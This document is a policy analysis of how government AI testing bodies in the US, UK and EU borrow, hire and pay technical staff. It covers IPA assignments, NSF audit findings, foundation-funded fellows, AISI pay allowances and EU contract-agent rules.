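The company's researcher would have to stay away from tests of the employer's own models. Rival companies, which give the institute access voluntarily, might well object to a competitor's employee examining an unreleased model. Without either kind of work, the researcher could still build testing tools or study openly available models, but would miss much of what the institute exists to do. The university researcher would be more useful, even with slightly older knowledge of how companies train their systems.

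A lender may also want its staff back when the testing body most needs them. In an AI emergency, METR or a university might need its own experts, and the IPA would let it recall them.

### Has the US centre borrowed anyone?

It is unclear from public sources whether the US centre has used IPA assignments. Its December 2025 recruitment page mentions federal hiring, guest researchers and non-profit collaborations, but not the IPA.

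The most likely IPA assignment is that of Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who became a senior adviser in 2024 and, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, was to lead the centre's work with civil society groups. He took leave with partial support from a university programme for scholars in public service, according to the Stanford announcement *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. His career post and the university's share of the cost would fit an IPA assignment well, but he could also have held a temporary federal appointment during his leave.

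Conrad Stosz arrived that April on a temporary assignment from the White House budget office and by August had become the centre's permanent head of policy, MeriTalk reported. His loan was not an IPA assignment, because he already worked for the federal government and the IPA covers only loans between the government and outside organisations. His move still shows how a loan can work as a trial for both sides, a use that OPM discourages for IPA assignments.

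The lack of any mention of the IPA is weak evidence that the centre hasn't used it. GAO found that OPM itself did not have complete data on which agencies were borrowing people and recommended that it collect this data, but OPM disagreed.

### What auditors found at the National Science Foundation

The best evidence on borrowed staff comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of America's university research. It borrows academics, called rotators, to help decide which projects to support. In 2012 rotators made up 12% of its workforce. At the five other science agencies NSF's auditors contacted, the share was below 1%.

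The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) compared 184 full-time assignees with permanent staff in similar jobs and estimated that the assignees cost about $6.7 million more a year.

| Extra cost | Average per assignee, per year |
|---|---|
| Salary | $16,420 |
| Benefits such as pensions and health insurance | $4,278 |
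| Lost consulting income | $1,836 |
| Relocation and temporary living costs | $7,819 |
| Travel for the assignee's own research | $5,856 |
| State taxes | $239 |
| Total | $36,448 |

The salary figure is too high because the auditors counted it as a cost when an assignee earned more than the average permanent employee in the same kind of job, but didn't count it as a saving when an assignee earned less. However, they left out the cost of constantly recruiting replacements. GAO later found that assignees made up about 12% of NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs, according to a summary of GAO's *National Science Foundation*. This also suggests that assignees cost more per person than other staff, though many hold senior jobs that would be expensive anyway.

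For a testing body, an extra $36,000 is small compared with the gap between government and industry pay. The lost time may matter more. NSF let assignees spend up to 50 working days a year, roughly a fifth of the working year, on their own research, and 93% of them took part. This keeps researchers up to date, but a team of ten that used the full allowance would have the working time of about eight people.

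The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023) describes how NSF borrowed someone for an executive job even though the person's employer had not joined the IPA programme. A second institution, which had joined, gave the person an unpaid research post that began and ended on the same days as the NSF job, so the loan was largely nominal. NSF negotiated a salary of $250,000, above the $189,600 limit for senior federal executives. A senior official at the second institution then falsely certified that it was already paying that amount. Federal prosecutors declined to take the case.

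The auditors found this in a sample of 25 assignments chosen by judgement, not at random, so it is weak evidence of how common such loans are. An AI company's researcher could use the same workaround. The company can't lend staff to the US centre, but a friendly university could offer the researcher an unpaid affiliation and then lend them. The 90-day rule is meant to prevent this, but at the time NSF did not check employment histories itself.

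Auditors also worried about conflicts of interest, because NSF borrows people from the universities that apply for its grants. After the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), NSF reviewed its controls and concluded that no changes were needed because assignees were very unlikely to gain access to their own proposals. A testing body that borrowed staff from an evaluator would similarly have to consider whether they could see its files on contracts and rival bids.

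The longest-running problem was the use of assignees as supervisors. OPM made clear in July 2022 that assignees could not act as full supervisors, but NSF still had 27 doing so in October 2024, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). They held half of the 36 division director posts and six of the eight assistant director posts, which are among the most senior jobs at NSF. OPM told NSF directly in September 2024 that this had to stop, but NSF went on advertising supervisory jobs to outsiders.

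NSF had reasons to delay, since it had a fixed number of senior federal posts to move the duties into and had to amend agreements it had already signed. But an agency that fills its top jobs with borrowed staff can be left with nobody else to do them.

NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a staff memo, set a target of cutting temporary staff from 368 to 70 and gave managers 30 days to move assignees out of senior executive posts. FYI reported that by spring 2026 NSF had put new directorate heads in charge, while assistant directors kept a role in scientific leadership. A testing body could divide the roles this way from the start, with a career official managing the staff and a borrowed scientist leading the research.

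### Fellows paid by foundations

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* started a dispute over AI fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge and pays them while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows.

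Critics objected to the funders' ties to AI companies and to the fellows' likely influence on policy. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that fellows who worried about distant catastrophes would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought they might support licensing rules that would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

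Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the money it gave OpenAI was a grant for safety work and brought it no shares. He also argued that the proposed rules would burden the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

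The evidence doesn't fully support either side. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody looked at beliefs. But it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also cited a source close to Horizon who said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism's ideas, and noted that some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

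Neither article shows a funder telling a fellow what to do. Horizon says that host offices decide the work, and the offices that replied to Politico broadly agreed. The stronger worry is that the foundation has helped to decide which specialists are available for free, because a busy office that can't afford a specialist will tend to accept a good one who is free. Even in a federal agency, the conflict-of-interest laws would not necessarily cover this, because they apply to the interests of the fellow and the fellow's employer, not the donor's.

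Without a fellow, an office may have no specialist at all. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and hoped that fellowships would one day be unnecessary. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge profile written for donors, reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters consider this a success, while critics see influence that continues after the funding ends. Horizon is still growing, and took applications until the end of August 2026 for fellowships that start in 2027 and are funded for one or two years, according to a Horizon notice.

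Both articles cite the IPA as the law that lets Horizon pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies. This is doubtful for Congress, because the regulations cover the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but do not list senators' offices or committees, which have their own rules. A fellow whom a non-profit hired only for a placement in a federal agency might also struggle to show the required 90 days in a career job.

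### Section 303 of the Senate bill

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill that would double NIST's quota of technical experts, would also regulate borrowed staff. Section 303 defines a "temporary fellow" as a fellow, contractor, consultant or anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee.

Before such a fellow did any work on AI under the Act, the fellow and the agency head would both have to sign a certificate that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", which are tasks that only government employees should do, such as setting policy or committing public money. Running a test on a model probably isn't one of these, but negotiating with a company over access to the model might be. The agency head would have 30 days to send a copy of the certificate to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees.

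Each agency's inspector general would also audit the arrangements every year and report how many fellows there were, who paid them, what they did, what legal authority the agency used and whether everyone kept to the certificates. This would fill much of the gap that GAO found in OPM's data, at least for work under the Act.

The clause has three gaps, though. An IPA assignee on a detail would need a certificate, while one with a temporary appointment would not, even if they did the same job, because an appointment makes the person a federal employee. An auditor could report that Horizon paid a fellow without naming Horizon's donors, although David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees House ethics investigations, had called for full disclosure of where fellows come from. The section also covers only executive agencies, so it would not have applied to the Horizon fellow who was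 in the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Young, in 2023. His spokesperson said the fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

The certificate could also delay the staff loans it is meant to regulate. Every contractor and guest researcher would need the agency head's signature before starting AI work under the Act, and the bill sets no deadline for signing.

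## Paying above the normal scale

When a testing body takes a researcher on secondment, the home employer can keep paying their salary. If the body hires the researcher instead, it has to match that salary or persuade them to take less, and ordinary government pay scales fall well short of what AI companies pay. Governments have four main ways to offer more.

| Device | What it changes | What still limits pay |
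|---|---|---|
| Higher grade | The body ranks the job more highly | The top of the higher grade |
| Market allowance | The body adds a sum to the grade's normal salary | Whatever the department will approve |
| Broad pay band | A manager picks a salary within a wide range | The top of the band and any general cap |
| Statutory waiver | A law frees certain jobs from the usual scale or cap | The limit in that law |

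A higher grade suits a job like director of the UK's AI Security Institute, for which the June 2026 advert *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500. The director and the chief research officer jointly lead about 200 staff, so a senior grade is easy to justify. It is much harder to justify for an engineer who manages nobody, because the department would have to exaggerate the job. Other departments could then do the same for their own engineers. The institute instead keeps its researchers' base pay at civil service rates and adds a technical allowance.

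### The institute's scale

The current figures appear in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers with ideas about controlling future AI agents. The last column of the table applies the institute's 28.97% employer pension contribution only to the base salary, because the allowance does not count towards the pension.

| Level | Base | Allowance | Total | Employer pension contribution |
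|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 raises take-home pay by at least £10,000 but does not increase the pension contribution.

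The totals seem to have stayed the same for some time. The Stack, a technology news site, described a job with a base of £54,710 at what was then the AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert later listed a Level 5 base of £55,805. Another advert, on the jobs site Jobsgopublic, listed £58,040, and the base is now £61,620. The smallest package was exactly £105,000 in all four cases, so the institute evidently reduced the allowance by the same amount as base pay rose.

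The same thing happened at the top level. An earlier AISI advert listed Level 7 pay as a £68,770 base plus a £76,230 allowance. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. These are advertised rates, and the institute may have treated existing staff more generously or moved them up a level. But someone joining at Level 7 today gets the same £145,000 as an earlier recruit, which buys less if prices have risen.

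### What the allowance does to the pension

For a Level 7 researcher, the department contributes £21,613 a year to the pension. It would contribute £42,007 if the whole £145,000 counted towards the pension. The contribution was £19,923 on the old base pay, so the rise in base pay added about £1,700 a year to pension contributions and did not increase cash pay.

A director on £145,000 would presumably get the full £42,007 pension contribution, since that advert mentions no allowance and bases the contribution on the whole salary. Two colleagues could therefore have the same pay but very different pensions.

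Candidates can easily miss that the employer pension contribution is calculated on base salary only. The research scientist advert listed a contribution of £24,624 alongside a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full amount. The base salary for that job was £42,495, so the real contribution would have been about £12,311. AISI's own pages apply the percentage to base salary, so the recruitment system probably calculated the higher figure automatically.

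The researcher loses less than the full £20,000 difference. The main civil service scheme promises a pension based on salary and length of service, so the employer's contribution does not go into a personal pot. Staff also contribute on the smaller base, which leaves them more cash now. That may be the better deal for someone who expects to stay two years and then join an AI company, but it is worse for someone who wants a career in government.

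### Why governments choose allowances

The civil service already had a pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, but AISI's technical jobs sit outside it. The institute says this is because the jobs require deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* page shows what the framework would have offered. At Grade 6, just below the senior civil service, base pay outside London starts at £76,879 and a specialist can receive at most £95,600 in total, so the largest possible allowance is £18,721. In London, base pay starts £4,000 higher but the maximum total is the same, so the allowance can't exceed £14,721. The Home Office's base pay is slightly higher than the institute's at Level 7, so the institute's package is larger only because of its allowance.

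Under the framework, the Home Office also asks the candidate to accept a provisional offer before it decides the allowance. The candidate then has ten working days to assess their own skills, and the Home Office has ten more to consider the evidence. This is awkward for a researcher who also has an offer from a company, because they would have to accept the provisional offer without knowing their salary. But AISI publishes its pay range in advance, and its recruiters explain where a candidate falls within it.

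An allowance is easier to remove than base pay. The Home Office reviews its allowance every year, can reduce or withdraw it at any time, and pays it only while the person stays in a qualifying job. If demand for AI researchers collapsed, a department could stop paying the premium without cutting anyone's base pay. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page tells candidates that its allowance is part of their salary and that they can spend it as they like, but it doesn't say whether the institute could withdraw it.

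The allowance also doesn't change the grade, so a department can pay one group more without revisiting everyone else's pay. It still counts towards the salary that triggers the need for the Civil Service Commission's approval. If 100 researchers were at the bottom of Level 5, leaving their allowances out of the pension would also save the department about £1.26 million a year.

This shifts the risk from the department to the employee. A Level 7 researcher who moved to an ordinary policy job on the same base salary would lose £70,395, or 49% of their pay. That makes moving elsewhere in government expensive, even to jobs where ministers might benefit from someone who understands the technology. Moving to a company would probably increase the researcher's pay.

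### American bands and the federal cap

The US centre relies on broad pay bands. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* pay table for 2026 gives Washington scientists and engineers in the fourth band $121,785 to $187,093, or more if they supervise others. The fifth band runs from $169,279 to $197,200. The centre has advertised for research scientists in both bands. According to NIST, fifth-band applicants must have designed and led AI evaluation research, while fourth-band applicants need only have carried out research well.

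A manager can therefore pay one fourth-band researcher $65,000 more than another without changing the job's grade. The bands also overlap, so an excellent researcher in the fourth band can earn more than a new arrival in the fifth.

The discretion ends at $197,200, the salary at level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is the pay scale for senior political appointees. This cap on ordinary federal salaries is only $2,000 higher than the maximum that NIST advertised in December 2025. Because of the cap, a researcher at the top of the fifth band earns the same as a division chief, whose official salary range starts and ends at $197,200. At $1.30 to the pound, the British Level 7 salary would be about $189,000, so the two systems have nearly the same ceiling despite being quite different.

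Agencies can pay one-off incentives on top of salary. OPM's *Calculating Maximum Recruitment and Relocation Incentives for Service Periods of Various Lengths* sets the usual limit at 25% of annual basic pay for each year the person agrees to serve. The limit rises to 50% for a critical need, and the total cannot exceed one year's pay. Agencies needed OPM's permission for the higher rate until 13 February 2026, when OPM's *Final Regulations on Recruitment and Relocation Incentives* allowed them to approve it themselves.

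OPM's *Payment and Termination Calculations* gives the example of a Washington employee who earns $121,785 and agrees to serve for 18 months. That salary is also the bottom of NIST's fourth band. The agency could pay up to $45,669 at the usual rate and $91,339 at the critical rate. If NIST applies the same rules to the centre, that would be a serious offer to someone fairly early in their career.

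A recruitment incentive would do less for senior researchers, who are probably the hardest people to attract. OPM's *Recruitment Incentives* page explains that these payments count towards a separate limit on total annual pay, which for most staff is the salary of a cabinet secretary, roughly $250,000. Someone on $197,200 could in theory receive a $98,600 incentive for one year's service, but only a little over half of it would fit under the limit in that year.

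A statutory waiver can raise the salary itself. ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) summarises a rule under which OPM by default caps pay for posts it accepts as critical at the cabinet secretary's rate, though its director can approve more. Under the rule, employees cannot appeal if the higher rate is reduced or ended, so this pay is about as easy to remove as a British allowance. NIST already has 15 places for critical experts with a higher limit, the Vice President's salary.

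### The gap with company pay

The best-known comparison is Ian Hogarth's remark in 2023 that companies were offering ten times as much. It is hard to know how typical that was, because he was describing people the Taskforce particularly wanted and had reason to stress how difficult his job was. Ten times the institute's present top salary would be £1.45 million. Some researchers earn that, but it would be a poor benchmark for software engineers in general.

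Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that the institute pays less than the private sector, but they give no figure. Company job adverts are an incomplete guide to private-sector pay because they often omit the value of shares, which can be a large part of the package. The institute has not published its recruits' previous pay or the offers they turned down, which would show how the pay compares.

To work out whom the allowance could sway, the table compares three possible outside offers for a Level 7 researcher, whose base pay is £74,605. The two lower offers are assumptions, and the highest uses Hogarth's multiple.

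| Outside offer | Gap before the allowance | Share of the gap the allowance closes |
|---|---|---|
| £160,000 | £85,395 | 82% |
| £300,000 | £225,395 | 31% |
| £1,450,000 | £1,375,395 | 5% |

For someone choosing between the institute and a university, a non-profit or a small company, £70,395 could easily decide the matter. It makes almost no difference to a researcher with a million-pound offer, and even doubling it would make little, so that researcher will come only for some other reason.

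### Is pay what holds these bodies back?

The UK institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, even though the totals on its pay scale had apparently not risen since before February 2025. This suggests that pay was not the main obstacle to hiring. Hogarth's account of the Taskforce's quick growth in 2023 supports this conclusion.

Growth in numbers is limited evidence, though, because it doesn't show how many people refused an offer or whether they were better than those who accepted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government, but they link to the Civil Service Commission's article about its own hiring scheme, which is not an independent judgement of the recruits.

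Besides a salary, the institute promises candidates access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, influence on policy and freedom from the demands of a commercial product. This is recruitment copy, but the claim about access is plausible, since a researcher at one AI company would not normally get to examine a rival's unreleased model. The Stack quoted a commentator named O'Shea, who said that more and more people wanted to use their skills for the benefit of others. That is easier to say than to act on when it means a pay cut, but some people evidently do accept one.

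However, access is an awkward recruiting tool because the companies supply it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as under threat. If a company withdrew its models, the institute would lose part of its evidence and of what it offers its staff.

In the United States, the immediate problem in the autumn of 2026 was a lack of open jobs rather than pay. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September, listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. Raising salaries within a fixed budget also means hiring fewer people. The centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 50 people at the federal pay cap, with nothing left for benefits, computers or rent.

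Pay may matter more for keeping people than for attracting them. A researcher who joins the institute from a PhD programme may not have a million-pound offer at the time. After two years of testing unreleased models, that researcher is worth much more to an AI company, but the institute's pay scale has not changed. The mission and access may also matter less to someone who has had two years of both.

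The AI Security Institute seems to be worried about pay and retention. Its *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert, from around the middle of 2026, describes pay, reward and retention as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technical officer. The person hired would work on the technical allowance and develop "non-standard reward approaches". The institute probably would not have created this job if it were comfortable with its pay. This doesn't show that researchers are leaving in large numbers, since managers may want to act before they do.

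### Is it fair to everyone else?

The pay and reward job, which involves improving the researchers' pay, offers £44,620. Level 3 researchers, the most junior, have a lower base of £39,850 but earn at least £65,000 with the allowance, which is at least £20,000 more than the pay and reward job. The two adverts may use different years' rates, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

The objection is that people who work equally hard in the same organisation, on jobs the civil service ranks similarly, should not have such different pay. The institute needs security staff, recruiters and policy advisers to turn test results into decisions, and they may resent being paid much less than the researchers. The difference also causes a problem in the line of command, because a director who started on £100,000 would earn £45,000 less than a Level 7 researcher.

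The usual argument for paying researchers more than other staff is that pay has to reflect what other employers would offer. Fewer companies compete for a good policy adviser, so paying everyone the researchers' rate would spend a lot of money without changing whom the institute could hire. Paying specialists more than their managers is also sensible if the alternative is promoting good researchers into management just to give them a rise.

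That reply is convincing for someone who can find hidden behaviour in a neural network, but weaker for jobs that exist all over government. In 2025 the institute recruited a chief information security officer on pay high enough to count as director level, more than the Home Office's digital framework allows at Grade 6. The officer may have been worth it, but expertise in frontier AI safety does not obviously justify leaving the framework for that job. A fairer rule would tie the allowance to skills the institute can show are scarce, and require it to check the market again every year or two. The Home Office's annual review is a model, although the department's power to withdraw the money at any time would frighten off many of the people the institute wants.

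### Paying people to stay

Critics can also argue that higher pay attracts people but doesn't keep them. If a company can outbid the government once, it can do so again a year later, and the government will have spent more for the same short stay.

Whether extra pay helps keep staff depends on how the body pays it. The institute's allowance comes with the monthly salary, so it rewards the first month as much as the twenty-fourth. American agencies can tie a recruitment incentive to an agreed period of service of up to four years and pay it in instalments or hold it all back until the end. At the salary in OPM's example, a researcher who left after 17 months of an 18-month agreement could give up as much as $91,339. A company could offer to cover the loss, but that would at least make poaching more expensive.

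Agencies can also pay retention incentives to employees who would otherwise leave, normally up to 25% of basic pay for an individual. The February rule covers only recruitment and relocation incentives, so agencies now have more freedom to pay extra to attract new staff than to keep existing staff.

A British version might hold back £10,000 of the allowance each year and pay £20,000 at the end of a two-year contract. This would cost the department nothing extra, but candidates would see it as a pay cut unless the total went up. It would also give staff no reason to stay after the contract ended. The institute reported hiring 15 people on 24-month terms in 2025, and a bonus for staying longer would help retain them only if the institute first had a lawful way to extend their jobs.

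## EU contract agents and other temporary staff

EU law determines which temporary staff can get a permanent contract, and the technical specialists recruited for the EU AI Office cannot. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can't extend it beyond six. The rules come from a regulation that took effect in 1962, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (2026) reproduces with amendments up to January 2026. Its Staff Regulations cover permanent officials, and its Conditions of Employment of Other Servants cover people on contracts. The Commission adds detail through implementing decisions, which it can rewrite without new legislation.

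### Five kinds of staff

| Category | Selection | Pay | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Open competition | Officials' scale | Normally until retirement | Any, including management |
| Temporary agent | Application for a particular post | Officials' scale | Usually up to five or six years | Fills a post in the budget |
| Contract agent | Database or dedicated call, then tests and an interview | Separate scale | Six years at most in the AI Office | Supervised tasks |
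| Seconded national expert | Home employer puts the person forward | Home salary plus a Commission allowance | Normally up to four years | Assists officials |
| Special adviser | No competition | A daily fee or nothing | About 25 days a year | Advice |

Officials and temporary agents fill posts on a list that the EU's budget authorities approve each year. Contract agents don't need a place on that list, because the European Commission pays them from a general sum for staff. An office with money but no spare posts will therefore tend to hire contract agents. They made up about 20% of Commission staff in 2015, according to the Commission's 2017 decision setting detailed rules for hiring them.

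The regulation's list of contract staff does not include national experts because they are seconded from other employers. They can bring experience of regulating in their home countries, but the AI Office can take on only people who already have a job elsewhere.

Special advisers can have other jobs. The law defines them as people engaged for their special qualifications "notwithstanding gainful employment in some other capacity". The European Commission's *Special advisers* page says each must sign a declaration that their outside activities don't conflict with the role.

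In June 2026 the Commission used this arrangement to make Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, its unpaid Special Envoy for Industrial AI until March 2027. He would suspend his work on other technology boards, according to MLex's *Siemens chairman appointed as new artificial intelligence advisor to EU heads* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported that 41 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to publish his mandate, the selection procedure and its assessment of his interests. Four civil society organisations also complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, according to its *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). Someone who works 25 days a year can advise a testing team but can't do much of its testing.

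### Which contracts can become permanent

There are two kinds of contract agent, known by the articles of the law that define them.

A 3a agent does manual or administrative support work in an EU institution, or any kind of work in an EU agency, a delegation abroad or certain separate offices. In the Commission's departments, the first contract lasts one or two years. The Commission can renew it once for a fixed period of at least a year, and any further renewal must be permanent. Graduate-level staff must show that they can work in a third EU language before getting a permanent contract.

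A 3b agent does other work inside an institution, which includes nearly all graduate work at the Commission. The law classes these jobs as "auxiliary tasks" and limits them to six years in total. An AI safety specialist hired as a 3b agent at the Commission therefore can't get a permanent contract, although a Commission driver can.

Graduate work in the institutions is supposed to be done by officials who have won a competition, with 3b agents as extra capacity. The agents' contracts cannot become permanent because the Commission could then gradually build a second civil service, hired without competitions and paid on a lower scale.

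This rule applies to the AI Office because, despite its name, it is a directorate within DG CONNECT. If the EU had made it an agency, like the EU's medicines regulator, the office could have hired specialists on 3a contracts. The law also allows 3a contracts in other entities if a specific legal act creates them and permits such staff. Since the Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision, it could perhaps adopt another to make the office eligible under this provision. Lawyers might object that a directorate is not a separate entity, and the Commission shows no sign of trying this.

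Temporary agents are divided in a similar way. If the budget classifies the post as temporary, a second renewal must be permanent. If the agent is temporarily filling a permanent post, the law allows up to four years and one extension of up to two. The Commission has used this second type for the AI Office, with tighter limits. The European Commission (2025) advertised a legal team leader post there for one to three years, with one extension of up to two.

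A 3b specialist who wants to stay longer can enter an open competition or move to a 3a job elsewhere. After three years they can also enter competitions reserved for existing staff, but only for the two lowest administrator grades. Contract agents can take no more than 5% of each year's appointments in those staff groups, so the reserved competitions can't be the normal way to keep a whole team of specialists.

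### How the Commission selects a contract agent

The hiring department first assigns the job to one of four function groups. Group I covers manual work, and group IV covers administrative, advisory and technical work at graduate level. Even in group IV, agents must work under the supervision of officials or temporary agents, so a contract agent can't run a unit, however skilled a researcher they are.

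Candidates register in a database run by the European Personnel Selection Office. The hiring department searches it for suitable people and sends them to take multiple-choice tests, unless they have already passed. A panel then interviews those who have passed. For a 3b job, the panel can have just two members, one from the department and one from outside it, usually from personnel. The department then picks from the panel's list of successful candidates.

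A department that needs special skills can get permission to publish its own notice instead. If the tests can't be arranged soon enough, a 3b recruit can start work and take them within three years. This is probably the fastest lawful way to hire a contract agent.

Contract agents must normally be EU citizens. The Commission can authorise exceptions, and its rules let it open a call to other nationalities when the work requires it. Recruits must also know one EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of another, as far as the job demands. The law provides no exception to the language requirement, so an American who speaks only English could be exempted from the nationality rule and still be ineligible. Their degree would also need a certificate of equivalence from a member state.

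### Starting grade

In function group IV, the Commission's standard table gives grade 13 to people with less than five years' experience, grade 14 to those with between five and 17 years, and grade 16 to those with more. Time spent on further degrees counts as experience, including up to three years of a doctorate. Someone with a three-year first degree, a two-year master's and a three-year PhD is therefore credited with five years of experience, even if they have never held a job. They would start in grade 14, the same grade as an engineer who had worked for 16 years.

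A department can ask for a higher grade, and "labour market conditions" are an accepted reason. The law allows 3a agents to start only at grades 13, 14 or 16, while 3b agents can start at any grade up to 18. The Commission therefore has more freedom over the starting pay of 3b agents, whose contracts can never become permanent.

After that, pay rises slowly because agents advance only one step every two years. At current rates, a specialist who started in grade 14 would earn 4.2% more after four years, apart from the annual adjustment that all staff receive. The Commission reviews the grades of 3b agents who started in grade 13 if it renews their contracts after three years, but this rule doesn't cover those who started in a higher grade.

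### The AI Office's calls for specialists

The Commission opened its first call for AI Office technology specialists on 7 March 2024, according to era.gv.at's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Applicants had until 27 March. They needed EU citizenship, a relevant master's degree and at least one year's technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, a page run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The page listed late spring to autumn as the expected period for interviews.

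The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described recruitment as still under way in December, nine months after the call for applications opened. Some specialists may have started by then, since the department fills jobs from the pool of applicants as vacancies arise, but other applicants could have waited most of a year to learn whether they had a job.

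The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows that the terms have barely changed. Published in July 2026, it describes about 40 contract jobs expected during 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, from people who can test models for dangerous abilities to experts on AI chips. All the jobs are on 3b contracts that initially last one year. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) notice, from the same month, also offers a 3b contract, in function group IV.

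Applications closed on 8 September, so someone hired for one of the last jobs of 2027 would have waited more than a year. The Commission may still postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. The wait and the uncertainty make it hard for an engineer with a company offer to plan on a Commission job.

### The search for a lead scientific adviser

Delays affected the office's most senior scientific job as well as contract agents. When the office opened in mid-2024, it had no lead scientific adviser and no head of AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The Commission first looked for the adviser among existing EU staff. It opened the search to outsiders after finding no one suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

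Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued against an internal appointment. They doubted that an official would have the scientific credentials, and thought a weak choice would make it harder to attract other researchers.

The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notice offered a temporary agent post at grade AD13, with applications open from 15 November to 13 December 2024. Candidates had to be EU citizens with at least 15 years' professional experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). Dozens applied, but *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the post was still vacant in May 2025. It remained vacant on 19 December 2025, when *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI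 safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had finally filled the other vacancy, for AI safety head.

The University of Oxford later announced in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* that one of its computer science professors had got the job. The citizenship rule does not depend on where applicants live, so an EU citizen working in Britain could apply, but a colleague with only British citizenship could not.

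The Commission spent the early months of this delay looking for internal candidates, then took more than a year after the deadline to choose among the external ones. Neither a shortage of candidates nor a low grade easily explains the delay. Britain's Sovereign AI unit chose its managing partner in three months.

Grades do look like a problem one level down. The notice for the legal team leader required at least five years' legal experience, including four leading or coordinating a team. It listed grades AD5 to AD12, but an outsider would start at AD5, the lowest administrator grade, unless the Commission had a matching competition at another level or agreed to raise the grade. An outsider could start no higher than AD8, and could start there only in "very exceptional circumstances".

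### What a specialist earns

In a hypothetical case, a specialist with six years' experience moves from Madrid to Brussels on a 3b contract. They start in grade 14, live alone and have no children.

| Monthly pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic salary, grade 14, first step | €5,034 |
| Expatriation allowance, 16% | €805 |
| Total before deductions | €5,840 |
| EU income tax (estimate) | −€400 |
| Pension, health and other contributions (estimate) | −€750 |
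| Take-home pay | about €4,700 |

The basic salary comes from the scale in force since July 2025. EU staff pay tax on their salaries to the EU instead of a national government. The rates rise from 8% to 45%, but the upper rates apply only to the highest slices of a large salary. A Belgian recruit would normally get no expatriation allowance and would take home about €4,000.

At the UK institute, Level 4, the second lowest on its technical scale, pays at least £85,000 a year. British income tax, national insurance and pension contributions reduce that to roughly £58,300, or about €5,600 a month at an assumed €1.15 to the pound. The Brussels job pays 28% less than the London one before deductions, but only about 16% less after them because EU tax is so low.

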